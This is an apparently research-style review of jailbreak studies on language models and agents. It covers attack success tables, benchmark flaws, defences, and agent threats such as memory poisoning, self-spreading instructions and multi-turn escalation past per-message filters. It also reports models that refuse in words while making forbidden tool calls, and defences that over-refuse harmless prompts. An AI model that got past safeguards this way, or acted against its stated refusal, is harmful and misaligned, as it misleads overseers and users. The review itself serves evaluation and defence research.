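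Agents are the other growing target. Researchers now study attacks on an agent's plans, tools and stored memories, and on the messages that agents send each other. In June 2025, Mao and colleagues complained that jailbreak studies still dealt mostly with ordinary language models. But they define an agent jailbreak very broadly. In their example, an attacker gets a shopping agent to buy bananas when the user asked for apples. Mia and colleagues wouldn't count this as a jailbreak because it breaks no safety policy.

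### Defences inside the model

Several defences need access to the model's internals. Some look for patterns typical of jailbreaks in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) or its gradients. Others alter the activations or change how the model picks each next token. These methods are appealing because a disguised request may still look harmful inside the model. Mia and colleagues warn that they often transfer poorly between models and that attackers may be able to evade a fixed detector.

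Safety training also now involves more than pairing harmful requests with refusals. Researchers have trained models on attacks against the models' own refusal mechanism, tried to make them forget harmful knowledge, and taught them to reason about safety before answering. Protection still tends to be weaker against unfamiliar attacks and in unfamiliar languages.

There is also some doubt about how much older defences add to newer models. In one test, Mia and colleagues scored sixteen defences on security, usefulness and cost combined, and an agent with no added defence ranked in the top three with both models tested. Qwen3.5-4B, the newer model, gave harmful help on only 3.67% of plain harmful requests, which left little for a defence to fix. There was much more to fix under deliberate attack. Nine jailbreak methods succeeded 34% of the time on average against an undefended agent, and AutoDAN,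 by then almost three years old, succeeded 76% of the time.

Researchers are still publishing papers on defences in 2026. For example, *TERM* adjusts signals inside the model, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* combines defences at different stages.

### Seventeen attacks in one test

Most attack papers differ in their models, requests and judges, so their success rates can't be compared directly. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on nine models, using the same 160 forbidden questions, the same judge and common limits on how long each search could run. They presented the results in 2025 at ACL, a major language-processing conference. The attacks fall into six families according to how they produce the prompt. One family uses no jailbreak prompt and only varies the model's text-generation settings.

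The table gives average success rates, first without added defences and then with eight defences running together.

| Attack | Family | No added defence | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | heuristic search | 87% | 0% |
| AutoDAN* | heuristic search | 70% | 0% |
| Generation Exploitation* | generation settings | 68% | not reported |
| TAP | feedback | 65% | 19% |
| PAIR | feedback | 64% | 16% |
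| DrAttack | disguise | 63% | 36% |
| AIM | hand-written | 62% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | heuristic search | 58% | 0% |
| GCG* | feedback | 57% | 2% |
| MasterKey | fine-tuned attacker | 56% | 0% |
| COLD* | feedback | 45% | 17% |
| Devmoderanti | hand-written | 43% | 0% |
| Devmode v2 | hand-written | 43% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter* | fine-tuned attacker | 34% | 4% |
| Zulu | disguise | 30% | 4% |
| Combination | disguise | 28% | 6% |
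| Base64 | disguise | 16% | 2% |

\* These attacks ran only on the five open models.

The models answered 42% of the questions without any attack, mostly in categories that companies' policies forbid but models seldom refuse, such as political campaigning. On average, four of the 17 attacks did worse than simply asking, and three more did only one to three points better. But the attacks had a large effect on questions that models normally refuse. For illegal activities, the success rate rose from 3% without an attack to 42% across all attacks.

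The ranking also mixes averages over nine models with averages over five. On the five open models, GCG and TAP both average 57% and PAIR averages 53%, although the ranking seems to put TAP and PAIR comfortably ahead of GCG. GCG was by far the slowest, taking an average of 36 hours to complete the questions, compared with under 12 for AutoDAN.

Several published gains held up. LAA, a random search from 2024 that needs no access to the model's internals, was the best attack overall. It succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 0% to 2% for the three hand-written prompts. PAIR and TAP succeeded at least 40% of the time on every model. The disguises worked much less consistently across models. Translation into Zulu succeeded more than 75% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 18% of the time on Vicuna, probably because Vicuna can't process Zulu well enough to answer.

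Chu and colleagues found little support for the claim that GCG's strings transfer between models. They prepared attacks on Vicuna and sent them to the other eight models, where GCG's attacks succeeded 35% of the time on average, compared with 40% for plain questions and 63% for LAA's prompts. This doesn't quite refute Zou and colleagues, who sought strings that work for many requests, whereas Chu and colleagues ran a separate search for each question. Developers had also had time to respond to GCG.

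The defences changed the ranking of the attacks. Success rates fell to zero for attacks that start from known jailbreak prompts, including LAA, because their prompts resemble each other and Prompt-Guard detects them. DrAttack, TAP, COLD and PAIR still succeeded sometimes because their prompts are more varied. Chu and colleagues therefore suggest giving heuristic search lower priority and concentrating on attacks that don't need a known jailbreak prompt to start from.

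That advice seems sensible, but the results probably overstate how well the defences work. Chu and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless requests the eight defences would block. Prompt Guard, apparently the same classifier, was one of the two defences that rejected every harmless prompt in tests by Mia and colleagues. An attacker who knew about the classifier could also look for starting prompts that it doesn't detect.

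The success rates in the original papers are mostly reproducible under the original conditions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns attack papers into working code. It re-ran 30 attacks in settings matched to the originals, and the success rates differed from the published ones by only 0.26 points on average, with individual differences from 16 points below to 20 above. Problems arise when people apply the published figures to other models or defences.

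### Which models do researchers attack?

The earliest papers attacked GPT-3, and later ones mostly attacked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and the smaller Llama models. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), Chu and colleagues tested all of these, along with ChatGLM3, PaLM 2 and DeepSeek-V3. They posted a first version in February 2024 and added newer models before publication in July 2025. By then Vicuna was 28 months old, the version of GPT-4 they tested was about 25 months old, Llama 2 was 24 months old, and DeepSeek-V3, the newest, was seven months old.

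Mia and colleagues set out in 2026 to check which findings still hold for modern models. They tested two small models, with four and eight billion parameters, one of which was Llama 3.1, released in July 2024.

Researchers have decent reasons for this. Attacks like GCG need a model whose internals are public, and a small one takes little computing power to run. Using the same models as earlier papers also makes results easier to compare. Anyone may download DeepSeek-V3, but Chu and colleagues lacked the computing power to run it and had to use it through an online service.

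Newer models aren't uniformly safer. Of the nine models tested, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average attack success rate, at 75%, and Llama 3.1 had the lowest, at 26%. Asking Llama 3.1 the same questions without a jailbreak succeeded more often (39%), apparently because the model had learned to recognise the jailbreak text itself. Chu and colleagues think the focus on OpenAI's models may also have affected the results, since many attacks were originally built for them.

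A model can change during a study even if its name stays the same. Every two weeks from January to August 2024, Chu and colleagues repeated the attacks that need no access to a model's internals. On 16 February, OpenAI pointed the name "GPT-3.5" to a newer version, and every attack except PAIR became less successful. The hand-written prompts largely stopped working. GPT-4 stayed on the same version throughout, and its results were steadier.

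### Long conversations

Researchers have studied multi-turn attacks as a separate topic since at least 2024, and newer methods such as TROJail train an attacking model to plan a whole conversation. But the common tests largely leave out multi-turn attacks. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024) used nine attacks, Chu and colleagues used 17, and Mia and colleagues used nine in their main comparison of jailbreak robustness. All three sets include AutoDAN, GCG, PAIR and TAP, which date from 2023, and none includes an escalating conversation. PAIR and TAP do send many prompts, but each is a new attempt, and the target doesn't see the earlier ones.

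Hong and colleagues give multi-turn attacks their own category but test 20 attacks using only single prompts. In describing the field, they cite seven works as examples of multi-turn attacks and 19 as examples of ways to alter a prompt. Because these are only examples, they are weak evidence of the true proportion of work on each.

Conversations are harder to test than single prompts. A researcher can send one fixed set of prompts to every model, but in a conversation the next message depends on the model's last reply, so two models soon face different attacks. Each test also takes more queries, and the researcher has to decide how many turns to allow.

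Leaving out multi-turn attacks matters because many defences check one message at a time. Gradual escalation can get past a filter that only catches obviously harmful requests, and a check on the first message misses whatever comes later. People who use chat models seriously tend to have long conversations with them, so a success rate from single prompts may be a poor guide to what a persistent user could get. Agent research has some of the same gap, since AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, doesn't include multi-turn attacks.

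## Which harms do the papers test, and why mostly harmful text in a chat?

Researchers who test jailbreaks usually take their forbidden requests from public sets, the best known of which are AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. The requests in these sets ask for harmful text, in English, in a single message. The main reasons seem to be practical. Text is easy to collect and grade, shared sets let researchers compare results, and the first products that people jailbroke were chatbots. Text is also worth testing because written help with a biological weapon could do enormous damage even if the model used no tools, but few of the requests concern such weapons.

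### The four main request sets

AdvBench is the oldest of these benchmarks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to test an attack called GCG. One part is 500 short harmful strings that the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly. The other part, which later papers tend to use, is 500 instructions on themes such as threats, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. According to Mao and colleagues, the two parts have since grown to 574 strings and 520 instructions.

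For AdvBench, Zou and colleagues chose content that most safety-trained models already refused to produce, because they wanted to test whether GCG could get past a refusal, not start a debate about what models should be allowed to write. They expected that the set might need adjusting as developers changed what their models refuse. So they didn't mean AdvBench to represent the harms that matter most.

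For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote 510 requests by hand with the summary as a guide. Of these, 200 resemble those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background information, and 110 come with an image.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has a smaller set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic so that researchers can check for over-refusal. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues wrote or collected 313 requests in six categories that five companies' policies all forbid.

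| Set | Requests | Harm categories | Language | Turns | What counts as success for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | no fixed categories | English | one | a reasonable attempt to carry out the request |
| HarmBench | 510 | cybercrime; chemical and biological weapons and drugs; copyright; misinformation; harassment; illegal activities; general harm | English | one | the model does what the request asks or clearly tries to (for copyright, it must reproduce the text) |
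| JailbreakBench | 100, plus 100 harmless | ten, from OpenAI's usage policies | English | one | a language model judges the answer unsafe |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | illegal goods and services; non-violent crimes; hate, harassment and discrimination; disinformation and deception; violence; sexual content | English | one | a score from 0 to 1, higher for specific and convincing answers |

The sets of test requests overlap. Chao and colleagues took 18 of their 100 requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or a competition that preceded it. About a tenth of StrongREJECT also comes from AdvBench. An attack's success on several of these sets is therefore slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

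The sets also measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues count malicious code as a success even if it doesn't run, because they want to measure the model's willingness to help separately from its ability. Souly and colleagues measure whether the answer would be useful to the person asking.

### Duplicates, impossible requests and easy answers

Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 instructions in AdvBench ask how to make a bomb. (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) counts several dozen, presumably on a looser reading.) An attack that happens to work well on this one question can gain almost five percentage points in attack success rate (ASR). Souly and colleagues say the requests repeat because a language model wrote them.

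Other requests have no harmful answer. AdvBench includes a request for a music video, which a text model can't make. In another set, the user asks whether they have cancer "based on these symptoms" but doesn't describe any. A third set includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which should not be in any model's training data. A judge that only checks for refusals may still count any other reply to these requests as a successful jailbreak.

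Some of the requests used in tests aren't really forbidden. Souly and colleagues mention one about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places and GPT-4 readily discusses. Mazeika and colleagues found that existing tests often included requests that honest people would make much more often than criminals, such as questions about genetic engineering that any biology student might ask. They tried to filter such requests out of HarmBench.

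Many of the answers are also easy to find. One of the HarmBench researchers spent ten minutes on Google with 20 random requests from each of three sets, and found answers to 10 of the 20 from AdvBench, 11 of the 20 from a similar set called MaliciousInstruct, and none of the HarmBench requests that come with background information. With a sample of 20, the true share for AdvBench could be from about 30% to 70%.

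Mazeika and colleagues consider it a fault to test for information that a search engine already offers, since a model that repeats it adds little to the danger. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, deliberately uses requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, because graders can then check the model's answers and researchers can publish them safely. Both choices are reasonable, but StrongREJECT therefore measures how useful a model's answers are on questions for which an attacker hardly needs a model.

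### How much do researchers reuse these sets?

There seems to be no published count of how many papers use each set. The closest is a table by Mazeika and colleagues of ten papers on automated attacks, most of them from 2023. Those papers used at least nine different ways of testing. The GCG and AutoDAN papers shared a set-up, as did the PAIR and TAP papers. Most of the tests that Mazeika and colleagues surveyed had fewer than 100 distinct requests.

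Researchers took up the new sets quickly. Chao and colleagues report that within two months of JailbreakBench's first release, several groups, including Google's Gemini team, had used parts of it. Researchers have also kept using AdvBench. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tests a guardrail on AdvBench and three similar sets, one of them based on OpenAI's usage policy. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) combines the 520 AdvBench instructions with six known jailbreaks to get 3,120 test prompts, and also uses HarmBench. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, a selection without duplicates that the PAIR researchers had made three years earlier.

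Shared sets of requests make results easier to compare, but two papers that both report results "on AdvBench" may have used different requests. Zou and colleagues used the first 100 instructions in one experiment and 388 in another, while later researchers have used all 520 or only 50. The 2026 paper on few-shot demonstrations used 300 of HarmBench's 510 requests.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 is one of the newest resources, and it too consists of single text messages. Maple and colleagues took its requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, from AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety test. They left out a twelfth AILuminate category, specialised advice. The rules for that category require only a disclaimer, which someone determined enough to use a jailbreak would ignore.

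They criticise earlier sets for each using its own list of harms, which means that a result for one type of harm in one set can't be applied to another. They also note that developers can train their models on public requests, which raises scores without making the models more robust. Their own requests come from the public part of AILuminate, but they plan to switch to the private part.

The table gives the share of unsafe replies to plain requests and to the same requests under attack, averaged over eight models.

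| Hazard | Plain | Under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
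| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The attacks did the most damage on the hazards that models handle best when not attacked. Maple and colleagues explain that an attack can overcome more refusals where models refuse more often. This is plausible, but each figure for plain requests is based on only 192 replies, and the 1.56% for violent crimes represents just three replies.

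The judge's errors are a bigger worry. On 859 replies that people had labelled, it classified 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have classified at least 37.9% of all replies as unsafe, and under attack it classified only 18.65% that way. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than the rest, so the judge's error rate in the results above is unknown.

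### HarmProfile

In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) focused more on what models write when they don't refuse than on whether they refuse. They gave 23 recent models apparently legitimate tasks that involved producing harmful text, without any jailbreak prompt, and collected 80,539 outputs in 15 categories and 57 subcategories. Of the nine earlier resources in their comparison, they credit only StrongREJECT with analysing answers beyond a yes-or-no verdict.

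Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful its outputs were. Half of the score comes from StrongREJECT's grader and half from how often another model judged an output to be worse than a competitor's. Every model produced harmful text in all 15 categories, but scores varied by model and category. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanising text, while Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 on help with jailbreaks and 0.35 on copyright. An overall attack success rate would hide these differences.

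Ma and colleagues also conclude that more capable models write more harmful and more varied text. The evidence for variety is fairly good (a correlation of 0.55 with a public ranking of models, p = 0.018). The evidence for harmfulness is weak, with a correlation of 0.35 that could easily be chance (p = 0.149). The two halves of the harmfulness score also don't correlate very well with each other (0.41).

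The instructions pushed the models towards severe and varied cases, so HarmProfile is better evidence of what models can write than of what users get from them. The models in this study worked as agents, with files and a memory of earlier rounds, but the harm that Ma and colleagues collected and scored was still text.

### Why text in a chat?

None of these papers measures why researchers concentrate on text, but their methods suggest several causes.

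Early jailbreaking research studied chatbots because they were what was available. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) examines 78 prompts from the jailbreakchat website. Zou and colleagues also assume a user who types a question into a chat program. Such a program could do little harm except through the text it wrote.

This assumption then became part of the definitions. Chao and colleagues define the goal of a jailbreak as making a model "generate text that is harmful, toxic, or objectionable". Their benchmark, JailbreakBench, includes only requests that a model can fulfil in text. This rule sensibly excluded requests for music videos, but it also excluded every harm that consists of an action.

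Text is also quick and inexpensive to test. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their requests, and grade the roughly 3,750 answers, in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Another group needs only the list of requests and access to a model to repeat the test. To test whether an agent misuses a mail account, researchers have to build an account that it can safely misuse and then check what it did there.

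Finally, once many papers report results on a set such as AdvBench, researchers with a new attack have to use it too if they want to show that theirs is better. Old requests therefore stay in use even when their faults are well known, as the 50-request selection from 2023 shows.

The first of these causes has largely disappeared, since the companies that made those chatbots now sell agents too. But harmful text is still cheaper to test, and the results are easier to compare.

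### Is text the right thing to test?

For some harms, testing text in a chat clearly makes sense. Maple and colleagues gave weapons of mass harm particular scrutiny when deciding what they could safely publish, because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and because attackers need specialised knowledge to cause them. If knowledge is what a would-be attacker lacks, a model can supply it in a chat, and giving the model a browser would add little. At least one public ranking of models, by FAR.AI, covers only weapons of this kind, explosives and offensive hacking.

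However, this argument supports a different mix of requests from the one researchers use. Only 24 of the 264 requests in the MLCommons benchmark are about weapons. HarmBench puts chemical and biological weapons in one category with drugs, and StrongREJECT has no separate category for weapons. About a fifth of HarmBench consists of requests for copyrighted text, which may well matter to developers but is unrelated to the danger of biological weapons.

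The public sets are also poor measures of dangerous help. A set that anyone can download shouldn't contain the questions a weapons programme would need answered, and Souly and colleagues avoided such questions for that reason. Under HarmBench's rules, a confident but useless answer about a weapon counts as a success. A high score on these sets therefore shows that a model's refusals fail, but not that the model would help anyone build a weapon.

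A defender of the sets could argue that easy requests are adequate substitutes, because an attack that gets past a refusal on one topic usually works on others. The MLCommons results give this some support. Models rarely answered plain requests about weapons, but under attack their rate of unsafe replies to these requests (17.85%) was close to the average for all hazards.

HarmBench includes requests that come with background information and that a search engine couldn't answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks nevertheless succeeded considerably more often on these than on the others. If that holds for newer models, tests that use simple requests make models look safer than they are in the cases where a model's help would be most useful.

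It seems right to keep testing whether models give written help with the gravest harms, probably using expert graders and test requests that are kept private. The case for testing so much other harmful text, and so little besides text, is much weaker.

### Harms and languages that the sets barely cover

The most obvious gap is harm a model causes by taking actions, such as sending a message or moving money. Harm that builds up over many messages is also missing. AILuminate evaluates each reply separately, so it can't detect a model that slowly draws a user into a delusion if each reply looks acceptable.

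Some harms that consist of text also get little attention. Neither HarmBench nor StrongREJECT has a category for privacy or for suicide and self-harm. The MLCommons benchmark has both, and its results suggest that jailbreaks aren't the main problem in these categories. Models gave unsafe replies to 17.71% of plain requests about privacy and 14.06% of those about self-harm, and attacks raised these rates by only two or three percentage points. A study that measured only the increase from attacks would miss most of the unsafe replies.

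Malicious code has its own body of research. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen sets of requests for it from 2023 to 2025. One of these, JailbreakBench, is a general set that qualifies only because one of its ten categories is malware and hacking. A paper that relies on a general set will therefore provide little evidence about code.

Researchers have mostly used other languages to disguise an English request. The attacker translates the request, then translates the answer back. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani on three small models and kept the best of the four results for each request. By the crudest measure, which counts every reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases. By a stricter measure, which also took into account whether the reply was specific and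 convincing, it succeeded in four. For one model, 31 of the 50 replies they checked by hand only translated the request back into English.

These models may know too little Zulu or Guarani to give a harmful answer, so the result may not apply to larger models. But when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier success with Scots Gaelic on GPT-4, they mostly got empty or incoherent text.

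We would learn little about people who speak these languages even from a perfect version of this test. They don't need the answer translated back, and they may ask about things that no American company's usage policy covers, such as a local ethnic slur or a rumour about a local election. Translating AdvBench into Zulu doesn't change the kinds of harm it covers. To test other languages properly, native speakers would have to write the requests and judge the answers, which costs much more than running a translation program.

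## What changes when the model can use tools and act?

An agent can do harm that doesn't appear in its final message. Agents also read text from more sources than chat models do, keep notes between sessions and sometimes send messages to each other. These differences give attackers more ways to attack and make it harder to tell whether an attack worked.

### The steps of an agent's work

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, divide an agent's work into eight stages. The agent reads the request, retrieves information, reasons, plans, chooses an action, carries it out, observes the result and reflects on its output. Simple agents skip some stages, and many agents repeat others dozens of times. Memory, tools and any channel to other agents are outside this loop and persist while it runs.

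Suppose an office manager asks an agent to pay this month's invoices. The agent plans to find the invoices, check each one against an order and pay it. It searches a shared folder, recalls from an earlier session that one supplier has changed banks, and calls a payment tool. The tool reports whether the payment went through, and the agent moves on to the next invoice. At the end it writes a summary for the manager.

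| Step | What can enter | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | a forbidden request, perhaps disguised | the agent accepts a job it should decline, such as paying forged invoices |
| Plan | the agent's own reading of the request | the agent splits a harmful job into steps that each look harmless |
| Retrieval | text by outsiders, such as a supplier's invoice | the agent treats a sentence in the invoice as an instruction |
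| Memory | notes from earlier sessions | the agent relies on bank details that an attacker got it to store |
| Tool call | choices based on all the earlier steps | the agent pays the wrong person |
| Observation | the tool's output, which may include outsiders' text | the agent follows an instruction in the output, or loses track of the original request |
| Final message | everything above | the agent writes something harmful, or writes a harmless summary of a harmful run |

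A chat model without search or memory has little more than the first and last of these steps.

### Entry points and objectives

Mia and colleagues classify an attacker's goal separately from the attack's entry point, because we can't infer the goal from the entry point. An instruction planted in a document could be aimed at theft, fraud or disruption. Someone who wants a company's customer data could plant such an instruction, ask the company's agent for the data or corrupt the agent's memory.

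Shahriar and colleagues could identify where the attack entered in 74 papers on threats to agents. In 42 of them (56.8%), it came through the user's request or the agent's standing instructions, which chatbots also have. Attacks came through tool outputs in 24 papers, the agent's surroundings (such as a web page or screen) in 20, retrieved documents in 17 and messages between agents in five. Shahriar and colleagues suspect that the focus on requests and instructions is largely due to convenience, because researchers can attack through the user's request without building any tools or memory.

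The objectives of attacks on agents are less like those of chat jailbreaks. Of the 79 papers that state an objective, 65.8% include attempts to cause an unauthorised action, 46.8% to extract data and 38.0% to get forbidden content, and many include more than one. But researchers often test for unauthorised actions through the same entry point as a chat jailbreak.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

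Harmful text usually does damage only once somebody reads and uses it, and a developer can filter it before then. Making a payment or deleting a file takes effect immediately. Some behaviour, such as sending a threatening email, involves both text and action. Harmful actions can also be harder to recognise than harmful text, because looking up a patient's records is routine for the patient's doctor but a serious breach for a stranger.

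A model that refuses a request in writing may still use its tools to carry it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call while refusing the request in writing. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to check that each call was authorised.

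Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, after all tool calls had finished, so these cases would include a model that looked up private records but then withheld them from the user. They would also include a model that attempted a forbidden call, was blocked by a filter and then said it couldn't help. Both models did something wrong, but exporting the records while claiming to refuse is worse.

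Gupta and Saha (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared the two settings more directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: the same request as text only, with tools available, and with tools and an adversarial framing. Across five models, requests that a model refused in text often led to unsafe tool calls. An activation pattern associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls in all five (AUC 0.76 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They say the pattern explains only part of the difference.

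Training on written refusals carries over to tool use to some extent. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that such training cut the rate of harmful tool calls by 19.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 61.5 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. A smaller Llama model also improved, but afterwards it made only 80.7% of the harmless calls it should have made. Each model was trained only once, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance.

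The software around a model can also weaken its refusals. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who turned GPT-4o into a web agent one component at a time. The plain model refused every malicious request. Clear refusals fell to 93.3% when the software put the user's goal in the system instructions, 73.3% when the agent also chose its actions one at a time, and 53.3% when it also received a running record of events. The model may treat a goal in the system instructions as a trusted instruction from its developer, or it may evaluate each step separately rather than the whole task. All three percentages would fit a set of only 15 requests, so the exact size of each drop may not mean much.

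A third possibility is that the request gets lost among tool outputs. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that process images refused less often when they used tools, and that repeating the original request and image before the final answer partly reversed this. But the effect of longer inputs varies by model. When Hadeliya and colleagues padded harmful agent tasks with extra text, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10%, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% to 40%.

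### Attacks that last and spread

Most chat jailbreaks end with the conversation, but if an attacker gets an agent to store a false note, the agent may retrieve it weeks later while working for someone else. Shahriar and colleagues describe one such attack, MINJA, which needs only ordinary queries and no direct access to the memory. The attack enters as a query, resurfaces when the agent retrieves the note, and may not cause harm until a later tool call. A test that resets the agent after every task would miss the attack, and deleting the original conversation wouldn't remove the note.

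Attacks can also spread between agents that work together, since agents tend to trust each other's messages. Lee and Tiwari demonstrated an instruction that copies itself from agent to agent like a computer virus. Such an attack grows if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average, so that number matters more than the success rate on a single agent.

It's unclear how many of the published attacks would work outside the laboratory. Mia and colleagues note that they rely on particular arrangements, such as agents that meet in random pairs or debate repeatedly.

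### Scoring the final answer or the whole run

In a hypothetical test, researchers run an agent 100 times on harmful tasks. The final message is unsafe in 10 runs, and at least one step, counting the final message, is unsafe in 35. The attack success rate is 10% if the researchers score only the final message and 35% if they score the whole trajectory. The 25 runs that make up the difference included an unsafe step but ended with a harmless message.

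The first rate is the usual ASR. With $N$ for the number of runs, $a_{i,t}$ for step $t$ of run $i$, and $u=1$ for an unsafe step and $u=0$ for a safe one, the second is

$$ R_{\text{trajectory}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_t u(a_{i,t})$$

The trajectory rate can't be lower than the final-message rate. If a developer adds a filter that replaces every unsafe final message with a refusal, the final-message rate drops to 0%, but the trajectory rate stays between 25% and 35%, depending on how many of the 10 runs had also gone wrong earlier.

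The trajectory rate depends on which steps count. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only actions that the agent carried out, not those that were only proposed or were blocked. Cartagena and Teixeira count attempted calls, and Mia and colleagues also measure unsafe plans. If the agent in 12 of the 35 invented runs planned something unsafe but never did it, the rate would be 23% when counting only actions carried out.

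Another complication is that an agent looks safe when its run fails early for unrelated reasons. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) therefore uses four labels: the agent never reached the dangerous point, behaved safely, began the unsafe behaviour, or completed it.

Checking each step separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each action may be fine alone, but together they can leak the passwords. The formula above would miss this unless the judge looked at the whole sequence, which some safety classifiers can't do. *AgentDoG* (2026) had to feed trajectories to such classifiers one turn at a time, partly because one of them, ShieldGemma, accepts only 8,192 tokens. It labelled a whole run unsafe if any turn was.

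That rule also lets a judge's mistakes accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of safe 20-step runs. According to *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), benchmarks that score trajectories usually check them with fixed rules written for each task. Such rules should avoid many of these errors, but they can only catch violations their writers thought of.

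### The experiment by Mia and colleagues

Mia and colleagues built one agent with tools, retrieval and memory, and kept its design fixed while they changed the attacks and defences. They used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in turn to generate the final answers. On both models, they measured over-refusal, usefulness and delay with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. They ran the nine jailbreak attacks only on Llama, with 50 requests from AdvBench.

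The table shows some of the results for Llama. Usefulness is the average of three scores that another model gave to answers to harmless prompts.

| Defence | Average success of nine attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Usefulness | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.00% | 8.0% | 76.00% | 13.64 |
| SmoothLLM | 20.00% | 10.0% | 66.63% | 59.31 |
| Self-Eval | 17.78% | 5.2% | 77.51% | 14.40 |
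| Self-Reminder | 6.44% | 22.0% | 75.27% | 14.67 |
| SafeProbing | 5.11% | 6.4% | 74.61% | 15.50 |
| JBShield | 3.56% | 87.6% | 32.20% | 10.98 |
| Paraphrase | 0.67% | 33.2% | 46.96% | 41.47 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.00% | 100.0% | 0.00% | 14.22 |

SafeProbing, which checks for danger while the model is writing, seems to offer the best trade-off here. It stopped most of the attacks, refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the undefended agent and added less than two seconds. Yet Mia and colleagues rank it just below having no defence, because their overall score measures security with XSTest's plain harmful prompts rather than the nine attacks. The attack results probably deserve more weight when choosing a defence against jailbreaks. However, all nine attacks are older than SafeProbing, so nobody designed them to get around it.

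These results still concern final answers. Mia and colleagues ran three other attacks on Llama, using tasks from AgentHarm, to study what happens inside the agent. The next table covers two of them: TRACE, which targets planning, and AgenticRed, which evolves jailbreak prompts automatically.

| Condition | Unsafe final answers | Unsafe planning | Unsafe tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.46% | 26.00% | 75.00% |
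| TRACE | 11.54% | 91.49% | 68.42% |
| TRACE with Self-Eval | 0.00% | 93.62% | 78.57% |
| AgenticRed | 25.00% | 35.14% | 60.61% |
| AgenticRed with Self-Eval | 0.00% | 26.09% | 60.00% |

The third attack, MINJA, targets memory. It raised unsafe final answers only to 17.31%, but 93.18% of the stored memories were unsafe, and the agent always retrieved the poisoned ones. Self-Eval again reduced unsafe final answers to zero, but 95.65% of memories remained unsafe.

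This is good evidence for the main claim, that a safe final answer can hide unsafe planning, memory or tool use. Someone who scored only final answers would conclude that Self-Eval had solved the problem completely. They would also underestimate how much it slows the agent. Self-Eval added less than a second per prompt on XSTest, but under TRACE it raised the agent's response time from 122 to 503 seconds.

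The results are much weaker evidence of how much harm the attacks would do. TRACE made nearly every plan unsafe, but final answers were unsafe slightly less often than without an attack, and the rate of unsafe tool use also fell. An unsafe plan that leads to no extra harmful action or answer is more a warning sign than a harm. The rate of unsafe tool use was already 75% with no attack, presumably because the tasks were harmful, so this measure is weak evidence of what the attacks changed.

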